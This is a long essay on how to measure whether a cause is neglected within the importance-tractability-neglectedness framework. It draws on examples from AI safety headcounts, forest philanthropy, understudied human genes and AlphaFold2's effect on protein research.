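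The result supports a more hopeful reading, that ordinary progress makes models safer without extra effort, only if the tests measure safety well. They may not, because people tend to prefer a more knowledgeable assistant whether or not it is safe. A correlation between models also can't show what caused the improvement, because the companies with the most capable models may spend the most on making them safe.

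More recent tests give mixed results, and the link between capability and safety is mostly weak. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points worse on average for avoiding harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher for avoiding harm.

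*LPS-Bench* (2026) found a clearer positive link between capability and safety in long tasks where a model operates a computer. Models that were better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among models with private weights. But it attributes this benefit partly to capability and partly to safety training. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

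Deliberate safety work seems to make AI systems considerably safer than general progress alone would. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety-specific training made agents much less vulnerable than an increase in general capability would have predicted. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models from different organisations could have similar capability scores but quite different safety scores, which would be surprising if safety came mainly from greater capability.

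## How the choice of boundary can create or hide neglect

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 1,100 full-time staff at safety organisations. Adding the roughly 500 people at AI companies who work on human feedback and similar methods could raise that total by almost half. Adding security staff, lawyers and the engineers who keep AI products reliable could raise it much more. Someone can therefore make safety look neglected or crowded by choosing whom to count. A critic can object that the whole argument depends on this choice, because almost anything looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough.

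Narrowing a problem does no harm if its importance shrinks along with the effort counted, as with the cash transfers in Shulman's town of 1,000 people. It is a mistake to count only the effort spent on the narrower problem while keeping the importance of the whole. An August 2025 critique of back-of-the-envelope ITN calculations (BOTECs) covers this mistake and several related ones.

### When importance and effort come from different problems

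The critique's main example of mismatched boundaries is "improving institutional decision-making". An analyst might estimate its importance by asking how much better the world would be if key institutions made saner decisions, and the benefit is presumably enormous. She might then estimate its neglectedness by counting only the people who describe their work in those words, and find very few. That count leaves out auditors, judges and investigative journalists, who have been making institutions more sensible for a long time. They have already taken many of the easy opportunities, so a newcomer will find fewer than the count suggests.

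A commenter on the critique saw the same mistake in the popular claim that billions or trillions of dollars go into developing AI while very few people work on safety. The claim leaves out regulation, public support and a lot of research on reliability. It also uses "AI safety" to mean technical research on catastrophic risks by people with a fairly specific worldview. The commenter still thought this research was probably neglected, but wanted a more thorough argument.

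Shulman and Arepo had disagreed about nearly the same thing in the discussion of Linsefors and Ace's post. Shulman compared causes by their expected harm and by what the world spends on them. He put the expected harm from AI this century at hundreds of millions of deaths or the equivalent (a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million). He put global poverty in the same range and climate change somewhat lower, at around 100 million deaths. The causes therefore differed mostly in spending, with a few hundred million dollars going to AI safety and nearly $200 billion to aid.

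His harm figure covers every AI catastrophe, but his spending figure covers only people who work specifically on safety. Arepo's alternative, counting all of Alphabet's expenses, would make AI safety look about as well funded as aid, but a boundary that wide would hide almost any neglect.

### The calculation with one boundary

Suppose that preventing every AI catastrophe is worth a million units of good, and that 1% more effort solves another 0.05 percentage points of the problem, as in the earlier example with 100 and 10,000 researchers. An extra 1% of effort then does 500 units of good. If we count only the 1,100 people at safety organisations, one more person raises effort by about 0.09% and does about 45 units of good.

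But other people are also preventing some of those catastrophes. Security engineers stop thieves from copying dangerous models, lawyers and officials hold companies responsible for damage, and reliability engineers remove faults because customers complain. Suppose that, after discounting work that is only partly relevant, they contribute as much as 9,900 full-time safety staff. This number is invented, and even Leech's rough estimate of uncounted work covered only academics. Total effort would then equal that of 11,000 full-time staff, and one more person would do about 4.5 units of good.

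The other consistent option is to keep the 1,100 people and count only the part of the danger that their work addresses. If that part accounts for 20% of the value, or 200,000 units, one more person adds about 9 units.

| Importance | Effort | Good done by one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI catastrophe (1,000,000 units) | Safety organisations only (1,100 people) | 45 |
| Every AI catastrophe (1,000,000 units) | All relevant work (11,000 people) | 4.5 |
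| The part that safety organisations address (200,000 units) | Safety organisations only (1,100 people) | 9 |

The mismatched calculation in the top row makes a recruit to a safety organisation look five times as valuable as she is. The two consistent results differ because they describe different jobs. Someone who joins the wider effort at random adds 4.5 units, and someone who joins a safety organisation adds twice as much, because those organisations hold 20% of the value and receive 10% of the effort.

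A fivefold error could easily change the order of two questions within AI safety, but it would not have put health in the developing world above AI risks in the 2016 ranking that EA Concepts describes. AI risks led in that ranking by a factor of more than a thousand.

Even with matching boundaries, a count can cover an unrepresentative part of the effort. The critique gives the example of comparing farmed animal welfare with wildlife conservation by what Americans spent on each in 2023. That comparison would mislead if Americans cared unusually strongly about one of them, if one relied more on volunteers, or if funding for one was changing quickly. Rapid changes in funding are a serious problem for measuring AI safety this way, because its main funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

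### Widening a problem to raise its score

An advocate can also make a cause look more pressing by defining it more broadly. Suppose causes A and B score about the same. The advocate finds neighbouring problems that hardly anyone works on and that together would be 1,000 times as valuable to solve as A. She then redefines A to include them, whether or not anyone can make progress on them.

A's importance rises 1,000-fold, while its neglectedness stays about the same. Its tractability should fall about 1,000-fold, but according to a popular rule of thumb, tractability differs between most problems by a factor of at most 100. So the advocate divides it by only 100. A's score is now ten times what it was, although the next dollar will pay for the same work.

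The critique illustrates this with a programme to vaccinate 100 people. Adding another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom vaccinators can hardly reach, makes the problem about 1,000 times as important. One more vaccination used to solve 1% of the problem and now solves about 0.001%, so tractability has also fallen by a factor of about 1,000, which cancels the gain in importance. The tenfold improvement came entirely from assuming that tractability could fall by a factor of no more than 100.

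People can do this without meaning to. "Preparing for the intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI would rapidly improve itself) sounds like a single task. But complete success might include dividing up the resources of other galaxies in the best possible way, which nobody has much of a plan for. The critique's author admits making this mistake in earlier documents about this field.

Still, someone who studies the whole area may notice a strategy that would help with several problems at once and that specialists would miss. The critique recommends assessing this kind of broad work separately, since it is only a small part of the work in the area and shouldn't get credit for all of it.

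### The hundredfold rule

The rule of thumb comes from *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, published in May 2022. It assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. The baseline is a problem that one doubling has a 10% chance of solving.

A problem ten times less tractable than this would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The post's author argued that most problems that people can solve in theory are easier than that. Even building a colony on Mars might be easier, since Elon Musk thought three launches a day of his company's Starship rocket would be enough, which was less than 1,000 times the launch capacity of the time.

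At the other end, a single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Such problems are rare among those that are also important and neglected. Most problems should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range. The solvability scale that 80,000 Hours uses runs from 0.01% to 100%, a range a hundred times wider.

The post allows for several exceptions. Teleportation may be physically impossible, and if it isn't, nobody knows where to start. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a yard has roughly constant returns, because each load takes about the same effort to haul away. Oesterheld had argued more broadly that returns can diminish on different scales and along differently shaped curves, so two problems that have received the same amount of effort may have quite different prospects. The rule also depends on the assumption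 that effort helps. A commenter reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance, thought almost all the interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good.

Another commenter asked what happens when one problem is part of another. If a researcher will solve AI alignment after 20 years of work, her work today counts towards both "solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow". It is the same work, so it must be equally valuable under either description. Since 20 years is about 7,300 days, if each day's part is equally important, today's part has to be about 7,300 times as tractable as the whole.

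The post's author replied that the rule is meant for cases of ignorance, and that someone who knows how long a problem will take is already outside those cases. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't help an advocate who has added 100,000 unreachable people to her problem, because she also knows a lot about how its parts differ.

People's choice of boundaries may partly explain why tractability seems so uniform across problems. As another commenter noted, fewer than 10% of people in the world are undernourished, but it would be unnatural to call global undernourishment more than 90% solved. People tend to define a problem as the part that remains, and to keep it small enough that they could make noticeable progress on it. Comparing the tractability of two problems therefore reveals little unless their importance is compared too. The choice of boundary doesn't affect the value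 of the next dollar, because importance and tractability change in opposite directions.

### What one approach can solve

People often apply the ITN framework to an approach, such as vaccines or alignment research, and give it the importance of the whole underlying problem. But an approach may solve only part of the problem, however much funding it gets. One critic of this practice doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI systems close to zero.

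Suppose half of the danger from AI comes from systems that escape human control, and half from people who use obedient systems to do harm. Alignment research can remove at most the first half. If the companies responsible for a fifth of that half ignore the research, it can remove at most 40% of the total danger. An analyst who starts with a million units of importance should therefore reduce them to 400,000 before estimating what another alignment researcher would add.

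Logarithmic returns have no such ceiling. Someone who kept doubling the effort in a logarithmic model would eventually credit alignment research with preventing the misuse of obedient systems, which it can't do. The same caution applies to a field such as space governance, where the stakes could be enormous but work done today may affect only a tiny part of them.

### The rainforest case

A calculation with consistent boundaries can still be wrong if people count only the organisations they know. This seems to have happened in the rainforest example, where Linsefors and Ace named just two groups, Cool Earth and the Carbon Fund.

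The data support jackva, the commenter who corrected them. ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate philanthropy, publishes the most detailed figures. Its report *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) identified $16.4 billion in foundation funding for reducing emissions between 2019 and 2023. Forests received $1.29 billion, about 8%, which was more than any other sector except clean electricity, with $1.83 billion. Linsefors had warned that her draft was years old and its references might be out of date, but forests were consistently among the top three sectors from 2019 onwards.

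The commenter had linked to work by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. In *Guide to the changing landscape of climate philanthropy*, Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh found that forestry and other natural solutions had benefited disproportionately from a surge in climate giving, partly because of large commitments from the Bezos Earth Fund. They built on earlier ClimateWorks data, so their finding isn't fully independent confirmation. Giving Green, which assesses climate charities, also considers forestry projects relatively well funded, citing $5 billion that foundations have committed to protecting 30% of the planet.

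A wider boundary gives the opposite impression. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) counts climate spending of nearly every kind, from government loans to households buying electric cars. Agriculture, forestry, fisheries and other land use together received $21 billion in 2024, or about 1% of the $2 trillion total. One Earth's *Minding the Gaps* also describes nature as underfunded, with 4% of resources going to areas like conservation.

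Both impressions are accurate. Investors pay for solar farms and drivers buy electric cars because they get something in return, whereas a standing forest seldom earns anyone money. Abraham and colleagues attribute the small share for land use partly to uncertain business models, and want public money moved from technologies that are already profitable to sectors with this problem. A finance ministry might therefore care most about the 1%. The 8% is probably more useful to a donor, because other donors are the most likely to fill the same gaps.

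A funding count soon goes out of date, whichever boundary a donor uses. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, estimate that foundation funding rose 30% in one year, to $6 billion in 2024.

The AI safety headcount also missed some organisations because its compiler didn't know of them. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the analysis had left out dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work. The compiler replied that the ones the commenter named had never come up in the search, and promised to add them.

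### Using one boundary for all three factors

The critique's remedy is to use the same boundary for importance, tractability and neglectedness. An analyst can first decide which work counts as effort, then define the problem by what that work could achieve. "Preparing for the intelligence explosion" then becomes something like "understanding the issues that an intelligence explosion would raise", which is less important but matches the work of the people counted.

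She could also count effort more broadly, or keep importance and effort the same and lower tractability, as 80,000 Hours does when outsiders contribute to a problem without aiming to. In the AI example, suppose she keeps the million units and the 1,100 people but assumes that 1% more effort gains 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.05. One more person then does 9 units of good, the same as when she narrowed the importance. She can adjust any of the three factors, but should correct for the same mismatch only once.

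A single boundary can also be too wide. The critique accepts that popular areas may contain neglected parts, and suggests assessing such a part as a separate problem. Forest funding may be an example. Between 2019 and 2023, foundations gave about $105 million a year for forests in Latin America, but only $22 million for Africa and $11 million for Indonesia. Another $90 million a year went to global work, some of which may have helped Africa and Indonesia. Indonesia's forests could therefore be neglected although forests in general are not. Showing this would require estimating how much good a grant could do in each place.

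New methods also make it harder to count past effort on a problem. Fracking allowed companies to extract gas that ordinary wells couldn't reach. Counting all earlier drilling would have hidden this opportunity, but leaving it out would have ignored the fact that the easiest gas was already gone. The solution suggested in the critique is to define the problem as extracting only the newly accessible deposits. A new technique for inspecting AI models might need similar treatment, with the problem limited to what older techniques couldn't find.

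### A comparison with probability

Philosophers have a similar difficulty with probability, called the reference class problem. A smoker who runs marathons has one chance of reaching 80 according to the statistics for smokers, and a better one according to those for runners. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is conditional on something. Her chance given that she smokes doesn't contradict her chance given that she runs. But he conceded that this doesn't tell her which to rely on.

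Neglectedness also depends on where the boundary is drawn, so the figures of 8% and 1% for natural solutions don't contradict each other. A donor still has to choose between them. A narrower boundary fits the donor's decision better but leaves less evidence to work with, because the case for logarithmic returns is weaker for a single question than for a whole field. The same trade-off arises in choosing a reference class for the marathon-running smoker, since few people share both her habits and her exact age.

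Unlike the smoker, who can get two different answers that are both correct, a donor who moves the boundary and recalculates all three factors should get the same value for the same grant, because the grant's effects haven't changed.

### Tests for a defensible boundary

A donor can therefore test a boundary by moving it. If widening "AI safety" to include security makes the same grant look ten times better or worse, the donor has misestimated at least one of the factors.

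An analyst who counts a harm when estimating a problem's importance should also count the people working to prevent it when estimating the effort the problem receives. If the first estimate includes the damage from stolen AI models, the second has to include the people who guard those models, even if they have never described their work as AI safety. Someone from a neighbouring field will often know of people the analyst has missed.

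A count of the people working on a problem should also include those working on competing methods. A commenter on Linsefors and Ace's post was interviewing at a startup that detects molecules using a technology called aptamers. The startup had little or no competition from other aptamer companies, but a huge amount from other companies that sell laboratory tests. Most customers presumably care more about whether a test works than about how. A new way to catch deceptive AI models likewise competes with all the existing ways, so counting only the people who use the new one would make the problem look more neglected than it is.

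Problems being compared should be similarly broad. The critique's author trusts rough ITN calculations most when they compare well-defined, fairly narrow problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Comparing malaria with AI safety is much riskier, because AI safety is broader, more speculative and harder to imagine solving.

It should also be possible to describe what doubling the effort would involve. For technical work on catastrophic AI risks, the critique gives a rough guess of about 400 more people much like those already in the field, along with organisations to employ them. One could then ask what the field had achieved in the past year, how much that was worth, and whether the newcomers would achieve as much or perhaps half as much. Anyone who finds 400 people hard to picture can ask the same questions about one new organisation of about 30. This would be much harder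 for "preventing every AI catastrophe", since it isn't clear whom to hire.

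## What a gap in a busy field tells a researcher

Once a researcher has settled on a boundary and counted the people inside it, a low count still needs an explanation. Thousands of capable people work on closely related questions, so it is hard to believe that nobody has noticed this one. They may have considered it and decided, correctly, that it wasn't worth their time, in which case a newcomer should probably stay away too. Or they may have avoided it for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as what funders pay for. A researcher can't tell which from the count alone.

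### When the gap is deserved

Some questions attract few researchers because they are very hard. From 2000 to 2017, the Protein Structure Initiative, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tried to work out the shapes of proteins, and it targeted many from large families in which no structure had been solved. According to Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins led to a structure in the public archive, and each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. This difficulty gave other biologists a good reason to leave many of those proteins alone.

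Other questions look untouched because people tried them and gave up. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so a question that ten people have abandoned can look just like one that nobody has tried.

A question may also have close substitutes, much as the aptamer startup had many rivals selling other laboratory tests. The biotechnologist who described the startup, in a comment on Linsefors and Ace's post, offered a heuristic with exceptions. If a solution is neglected inside a busy field, there are stronger grounds to suspect that people have a reason for neglecting it. A researcher can similarly check whether someone who wanted the answer to a question could get it another way.

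How much a gap should count against a question depends on who has already considered the question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a question is worth studying, then learns that 20 capable people considered it and none took it up. If each had a 10% chance of taking up a worthwhile question, the probability that all 20 would pass on it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they would always pass on a worthless question, the chance that this one is worthwhile drops from 50% to 0.12/1.12, or about 11%.

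Now suppose that taking up the question would have hurt their careers, so each had only a 1% chance of doing so. All 20 would then pass on a worthwhile question about 82% of the time, so their absence lowers the researcher's estimate only to 45%. She would also learn less from 20 people who all relied on the same senior professor's opinion than from 20 who judged the question independently.

A gap suggests that a question isn't worth pursuing mainly when researchers nearby would have wanted to answer it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* reaches a similar conclusion about donors: the more other funders share a donor's values, the less reason a small budget gives her to choose a cause. Animal charities illustrate the opposite case, in which donors' values differ. In *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay, Arepo found that only four of the 76 UK-based animal charities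 listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming. If most donors to the others give because they love dogs or horses, their choices are little evidence that campaigns against factory farming don't work.

### Why biologists ignore most genes

Some of the best evidence on how scientists choose problems comes from genetics, because biologists have a list of all the genes they could study. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger et al., 2018) combines data from 36 sources to examine why researchers study some human genes far more than others.

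They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its protein cells make. They then trained a statistical model on 90% of a set of 12,948 genes and used it to predict the number of publications on each of the remaining 10%. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Using just 15 of the features worked almost as well, and earlier researchers had suspected all 15 of affecting how easily a gene could be studied with traditional methods.

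Past research mattered too, as the 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

Biologists gave some weight to a gene's importance. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or other trait in a large survey of people's DNA, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. NIH funding followed a similar pattern. The model predicted how much money went to each gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding more than 3,000 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73. The disease links alone gave a correlation of 0.43, which is surprisingly low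 because funding research on a gene is one way to discover such links.

About 27% of the genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper's attention. Researchers already had data suggesting possible experiments for 83% of these, and at least three types of such data for 25%, which suggests that they were not all too hard to study. One little-studied gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018. Experiments then showed that the gene helps regulate the connections between cells.

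Biologists once had good reason to neglect many genes, because older methods didn't work well on them. The methods improved, but most biologists kept studying the genes they knew.

Career incentives probably helped keep some genes understudied. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to later lead their own research group. Outcomes differed little between those who studied moderately popular genes and those who studied the most popular. Stoeger told The New York Times (2018) that people working on familiar genes have a head start over those who must first make the tools to study other genes. The career finding is only a correlation, which could arise if weaker laboratories are more likely to give their students obscure genes.

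Funders didn't correct the imbalance, even when they were trying to support exploration. Some NIH grants for exploratory research don't require preliminary data, which should help someone starting on an unfamiliar gene, yet half of the publications from these grants covered the 5% of genes that were already the most studied. *Reply to “Far away from the lamppost”* (2018) describes a new NIH call for work on understudied genes, which would fund up to seven projects with at most $100,000 each for at most a year. A standard research grant provides more money and much more time. In Science Connected Magazine's *Most of the Human Genome Isn’t Being Actively Studied*, Stoeger said his impression was that many researchers would prefer to study less explored biology but don't get the extra support it requires.

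A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), looked for the point at which researchers drop the neglected genes. It examined several types of experiment that test thousands of genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, researchers had found changes in 18,295 genes but named only 161 of them in their titles and abstracts. An abstract has room for only a few genes, but the 161 were much better studied than average, while the 18,295 were about average. The researchers had found the neglected genes and then highlighted the familiar ones. Later papers that cited these studies mostly did the same.

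Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations, although there was no clear difference for large-scale experiments. Any fear that nobody would cite a paper on an obscure gene is therefore out of date. Avoiding such genes could still be sensible for a young scientist if they take longer to study, because she may need results before her contract ends.

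Richardson and colleagues could test 45 explanations from the literature for why researchers highlight some genes and not others. Of these, 33 were associated with researchers' choices. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a shared catalogue offered a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used as a laboratory tool) for the gene. The team suspected that this partly reflects past attention, since groups make tools for the genes they already study. If so, popular genes get more tools, which then attract more research to those genes.

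### When one obstacle disappears

The release of AlphaFold2 comes closer to an experiment than these correlations do, since they can't show how scientists would respond if an obstacle disappeared. AlphaFold2 is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Determining a protein's shape used to take months or years of laboratory work and could cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, biologists suddenly had free predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

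Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used a database of about 570,000 proteins. Only 8% had structures from experiments before AI-predicted structures were released, and the predictions mainly added information about the rest. Basic research on the proteins without experimental structures grew by an estimated 16–25% relative to the others, which suggests that some of the neglect had been due to cost. But the increase is modest given how expensive structures had been, so other obstacles probably remain. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early-stage drug research on these proteins over three years, though the data were noisy.

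Mohnen and Gans studied the laboratory work of determining structures, and their results are less encouraging. The release raised the number of new experimental structures by 41% for a protein whose entire shape AlphaFold2 predicted confidently. Further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise. The unsolved proteins that researchers did solve tended to be similar to solved ones. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* reports a more encouraging result from 245,396 structures, which show that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.

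The findings on papers and on experiments can be reconciled. A biologist who wants to know what a protein does can start from a free prediction of its structure, so more people study unfamiliar proteins. The same prediction is a close substitute for a first experimental structure, which makes solving one less worthwhile. To that extent, the remaining gap in experiments is justified. But Mohnen and Gans also point out that structures of unusual proteins would help train later AI systems, and that the laboratory doing the work may get none of that benefit, so it has too little reason to solve them.

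Overall, the evidence on genes suggests that the gaps persist more because of incentives and habit than because of a lack of merit. Difficulty explains much of how they began.

### Whether AI researchers behave the same way

Stoeger and colleagues suspected that their findings would apply to other sciences, and noted that mathematicians worked almost exclusively on smooth curves for centuries before studying very rough ones. Some of the same causes probably exist in AI. A question with a standard dataset and an accepted test is easier to publish on than one that first needs a new test, much as a gene is easier to study when a plasmid for it is available.

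But AI researchers seem to change direction faster. The inequality in attention between genes has stayed about the same since 2000, while the share of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% to 8.3% in seven years. An AI researcher can often start on a new question with existing models and code, and doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. The growth also suggests that a lack of workable questions wasn't the main reason for the early shortage of safety papers, although publishing many papers doesn't mean the problem is solved.

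Profit also influences AI research more strongly, because companies employ so many of the researchers. Companies have more reason to fix failures that their customers notice than to study harms that fall on other people or may only appear years later, so a gap in research on those harms is more likely to be undeserved. This is an inference from incentives, though, and the studies of genes and proteins don't test it. Those studies justify investigating a gap in AI research, but not assuming that it is a good opportunity.

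### How to tell which gap it is

No single check settles the matter, but several cheap ones can help.

| What to check | Signs of a deserved gap | Signs of incentives or habit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | Capable people tried and failed with methods still in use | Nobody tried, or the methods have since improved |
| Reasons that specialists give | A specific technical obstacle | Trouble with funding, publication or careers |
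| Other ways to get the answer | A rival method works well enough | No rival method answers the question |
| Who gains from a solution | The people who could have worked on it | People who neither fund nor employ them |
| A short trial | No progress, and no idea what to try next | A partial result, or several promising approaches |

C1orf106 had several signs of an undeserved gap. The genetic evidence was strong, its activity often changed in experiments, and researchers had methods that could reveal what it did. The aptamer startup had one clear sign of a deserved gap: its customers could buy other tests.

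Talking to someone who has given up on a question is probably the quickest check, since papers rarely record failed attempts. Her reasons may be out of date, so it helps to know which methods she used and when. Trying to answer the question takes more work but doesn't depend on her judgement. One commenter on Linsefors and Ace's post complained that effective altruists too often reject ideas because a sceptic can imagine something wrong with them, and wanted funders to pay more of the cost of testing them. A few weeks of work can be worthwhile if it might lead to years of useful research or save someone from years of failure.

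### Whether someone else will do it

Even if a question has been neglected for no good reason, someone else may be about to work on it. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. In the discussion of *tlevin's Quick takes*, Benjamin Tereick suggested asking whether solving a problem would be good, whether you can solve it, and how many other people are trying. He thought it useful to ask how many are trying because the answer helps you judge whether someone else will solve the problem if you don't. Whether you can solve it matters here too, since an easy problem is more likely to attract other people.

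Published work can be a poor guide to whether someone else would soon make the same discovery. Richardson and colleagues made a tool for finding neglected genes, and an early version led them to *Sfpq*, which nobody had studied in connection with ageing. Other scientists had shown that cells need this gene to copy long genes properly. The team therefore guessed that long genes become less active with age, found support for this in several species, and published in December 2022. Another group published the same finding in January 2023, and a third did so in March. Without Richardson's team, the finding would have been published only about a month later.

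The chance that someone else would find the same result can greatly reduce a project's value. Suppose a result is worth 1,000 units of good if nobody else would ever find it, and 50 units for each year sooner it is found if somebody else would. A researcher has a 10% chance of finding it. If nobody else would, her project is worth 100 units on average. If there is an 80% chance that someone else would find it two years later, her success is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100, or 280 units, so her project is worth 28 on average.

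This may be too pessimistic, because if the other researcher reads the result before starting, she can spend those two years on something else. But if both finish within a month of each other, much of the work is duplicated. The number of people working nearby is only a rough guide to which will happen, since two people who have nearly finished matter more than 50 who never plan to start.

### Levin's case against neglectedness

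Levin wanted to drop neglectedness and said, deliberately exaggerating, that the concept had been a disaster for effective altruism. He complained that people kept telling him "but that's not neglected" as a reason not to do something.

In his view, the amount of effort on a problem is only evidence about tractability. More money makes it more likely that someone has already taken the best opportunities, but people often spend money badly, so good ones can remain in a well-funded field. He thought a newcomer should ask whether she could improve on the existing projects or make the people already there more effective. The presence of those people is also weak evidence that the work is worth doing.

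Arepo had made a similar argument in 2017, that it would be strange for an entrepreneur to stay out of an industry because a lot of money had just gone into it. This is partly right, since investment can be a sign of demand, but an entrepreneur also has to worry about competitors, as the aptamer startup did.

A reply to Arepo's essay from 80,000 Hours suggested a way to model a field where money makes people more useful. Effective resources would equal the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If funding quadruples while the number of people stays the same, one more person adds twice as much to effective resources. But the field's total effective resources also double, so under logarithmic returns the two effects cancel exactly and the newcomer's value doesn't change. If marginal value falls only with the square root of effort, the newcomer's value rises by about 41%. A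 well-funded field that is short of staff can therefore be a good place to go, but the size of the benefit depends on how quickly returns diminish.

The main reply to Levin's examples was that they were neglected when defined narrowly enough. Dickens couldn't think of any good intervention that wasn't neglected. He said that if Levin meant polls about AI safety, nobody had been doing them. Levin answered that he meant ordinary political campaigns, which he thought had many easy improvements left to make. He suggested that people in politics find it hard to judge which strategy works separately from their other political beliefs. If he is right, a well-funded field has neglected work that didn't deserve neglect.

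The reply about scope saves the concept of neglectedness, but much of Levin's practical complaint still stands. A donor has to know that message-testing is a separate opportunity before she can count who is doing it, and she won't learn that if she stops at "US politics isn't neglected". No one in the discussion said how much money computational protein design was already receiving, so they hadn't shown that it was neglected even on a narrow definition. Levin's cases are good evidence that a large total is a poor reason to stop looking, but they don't show that a count is useless once someone has found a specific project.

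### Whether the formula assumes its own answer

In a 2019 critique, the charity adviser Founders Pledge raised a more technical objection to the ITN framework. The framework's three factors multiply to give the marginal value of effort, so someone who knows all three already has the answer and doesn't need to calculate neglectedness separately. Arepo had mocked the same feature by pointing out that the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, would cancel out too.

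One commenter on the critique gave the same defence as Cotton-Barratt, that the factors are easier to estimate separately. The commenter would struggle to say how much good another $1,000 would do in technical AI safety, but could more easily estimate how good a solution would be, how much of the problem doubling the resources would solve, and how much people were already spending.

This is a good answer to the objection about cancelling. People often find a quantity by multiplying others that are easier to measure, and the dragons are useless only because nobody can estimate the good done per dragon. But the answer works only if people can estimate what a doubling would achieve. Jordan Arel, another participant in the Levin discussion, found this very hard for an extremely neglected cause because there were so few projects to judge by. The formula may therefore be least reliable for the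 problems that score highest on it.

The critique proposed defining tractability as the share of a problem that one more unit of resources would solve. Under this definition, tractability depends on existing effort as well as on factors such as political opposition and the need for coordination. An analyst would first rank problems by their importance relative to the resources they receive, then consider whether the other factors are strong enough to reverse that ranking. The result is only a rough ranking, but the evidence probably can't support a more precise one.

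The critique recommends estimating a project's value directly, where possible, instead of using the ranking. It cites a calculation that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would save lives at about $2.50 each. This calculation doesn't require knowing total spending on asteroids. In *Evaluation frameworks*, Dickens also recommends making direct estimates for specific interventions and judging how strong the evidence is. So although he defended neglectedness against Levin, he didn't think the full framework suited every decision.

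Direct estimates must still account for other people's work. The asteroid figure is the value of paying for the system only if nobody else would build it. Another of the critique's examples uses the economist Lant Pritchett's estimate that all the world's economists cost about $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in extra output. If economists made that change 4 percentage points more likely, they produced $560 billion, or about $1.90 for every dollar spent. That is more than the roughly $1.70 per dollar from a well-tested programme for very poor households. But it is an average over roughly 40,000 economists, and one more might achieve far less. To find out, someone would have to ask what the existing 40,000 have left undone, which is why people started measuring neglectedness.

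Direct estimation also takes time, so a foundation can't do it for thousands of possible causes. Levin accepted that neglectedness might be useful for a first scan of them. Problems arise when people treat the result of that scan as a decision.

### Whether it misleads more about broad or narrow problems

David Moss argued in the same discussion that neglectedness is most useful for broad areas. Someone comparing malaria with other causes in the abstract may know that it is a big problem and that progress is easy, but still needs to know whether others are already providing all the necessary resources. Someone deciding whether to buy more bed nets doesn't need a separate score for neglectedness, because she can ask directly what those nets would achieve, given the nets that others are providing.

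Levin thought that neglect might be a better guide to choosing a specific solution than to choosing a broad area. It matters a lot whether somebody has already tried a specific solution, but people who see a large budget for a broad area are likely to conclude wrongly that nothing useful is left to do.

Moss replied that these were different claims. He agreed that rules of thumb mislead more often about broad areas, but said people need them there because they can't assess every project. He also agreed that earlier attempts matter for a specific solution, but didn't think that checking for them counted as applying neglectedness. That last disagreement is mostly about words, since neglectedness includes earlier attempts if it means how little effort a problem has received.

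Levin is right that a count is more misleading when it is used to reject something. The total for a broad field combines crowded questions with empty ones, so it can't show whether a particular project in the field is worth doing. *Everything is neglected* similarly argues that comparisons are more meaningful when they concern specific parts of a cause. Moss is right that a donor with hundreds of areas to consider has to start with a crude measure. Such a donor can use a large total to decide which areas to examine later, as long as she doesn't use it to rule out projects she already knows about.

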